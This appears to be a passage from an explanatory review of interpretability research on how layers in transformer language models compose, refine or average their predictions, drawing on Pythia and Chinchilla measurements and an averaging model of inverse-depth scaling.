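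Liu and colleagues measured the angle between consecutive hidden states in Pythia-410M. For 99.6% of tokens, each middle layer turned the state by a similar amount, about 26°. The other 0.4% hardly changed in these layers, and those that the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents. In deeper Pythia models, the average turn per middle layer was smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to depth. The first and last layers made large turns regardless of the model's depth.

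These results are evidence against composition as an explanation of most layers. Wolfram and Schein's comparison of models is also evidence against it. Composition predicts that layers with the same number match in different models, but they found matches at similar relative depths. However, the early layers of Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B did match almost one to one, so composition may apply near the start of the network.

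To decide between refinement and averaging, Liu and colleagues compared the directions of neighbouring steps and found only a weak correlation, which is evidence against a smooth path. They also fitted a formula with separate terms for width, depth and training data to about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study scaling. The depth term fell as 1/L^(1.2 ± 0.3), where L is the number of layers. This exponent is close to the 1 that averaging predicts and far from the 3 that refinement predicts. However, larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

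The exponent alone would not rule out refinement. In small networks without attention that learned to imitate a smooth process, the exponent was near 1 early in training and approached 3 only later. When the target was a sharply peaked probability distribution, training was so slow that the exponent stayed near 1. Language models often have to predict peaked distributions, so they could be refining a smooth path without having finished learning it. The weak correlation between steps is therefore the more important evidence.

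Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, examine how averaging could arise. Their model sees a list of inputs with numerical labels and must give the average label of the two inputs most similar to a new one. If every layer makes its own prediction and the model averages them, the expected squared error is

C + (S − C)/L,

where S is the average squared error of a single layer and C is the average product of two different layers' errors. With S = 1 and C = 0.2, the error is 1 for one layer, 0.4 for four and 0.25 for 16, but it never falls below 0.2. Errors that all layers share don't cancel.

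With ordinary softmax attention, each layer learned to focus on the relevant inputs, and the reducible error fell roughly as 1/L. With a linear form of attention that cannot focus this way, layers after the second brought almost no benefit. But Peng and colleagues designed the main version of the model so that its layers work in parallel and their outputs are averaged, so the result shows that layers can make different enough errors for averaging to help, but not that the layers of a language model work in parallel. They report similar signs of 1/L scaling in versions closer to a standard transformer.

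Averaging alone also fits poorly with how crooked the paths are. In a 32-layer model with the typical line-shape score that Aubry and colleagues measured, the average cosine between two steps is 0.025. If each step has length one and consists of a part common to all layers and an unrelated individual part, the common parts add up to a length of 5.1 and the individual parts to 5.6. If the individual parts were all errors, the total error would still be larger than the total change from the common parts. Some of the individual parts are probably useful work that only certain layers do.

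Liu and colleagues allow for this with a weaker form of composition, in which groups of layers have different functions and averaging happens within each group. As an example, they gave Pythia-12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". They disrupted the embeddings of "The Space Needle" and then restored single hidden states from the intact run. Restoring states in two separate groups of layers helped the model recover the answer. The earlier group seems to retrieve information about the Space Needle, and the later group seems to extract the city.

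Curth and colleagues' swaps of hidden states also suggest an order, since information left the changed word before it reached the last token. Exchanging layers over different distances could test the account. Exchanging two layers from the same group should do little damage, and exchanging layers from different groups should do much more, even after allowing for the distance between them.
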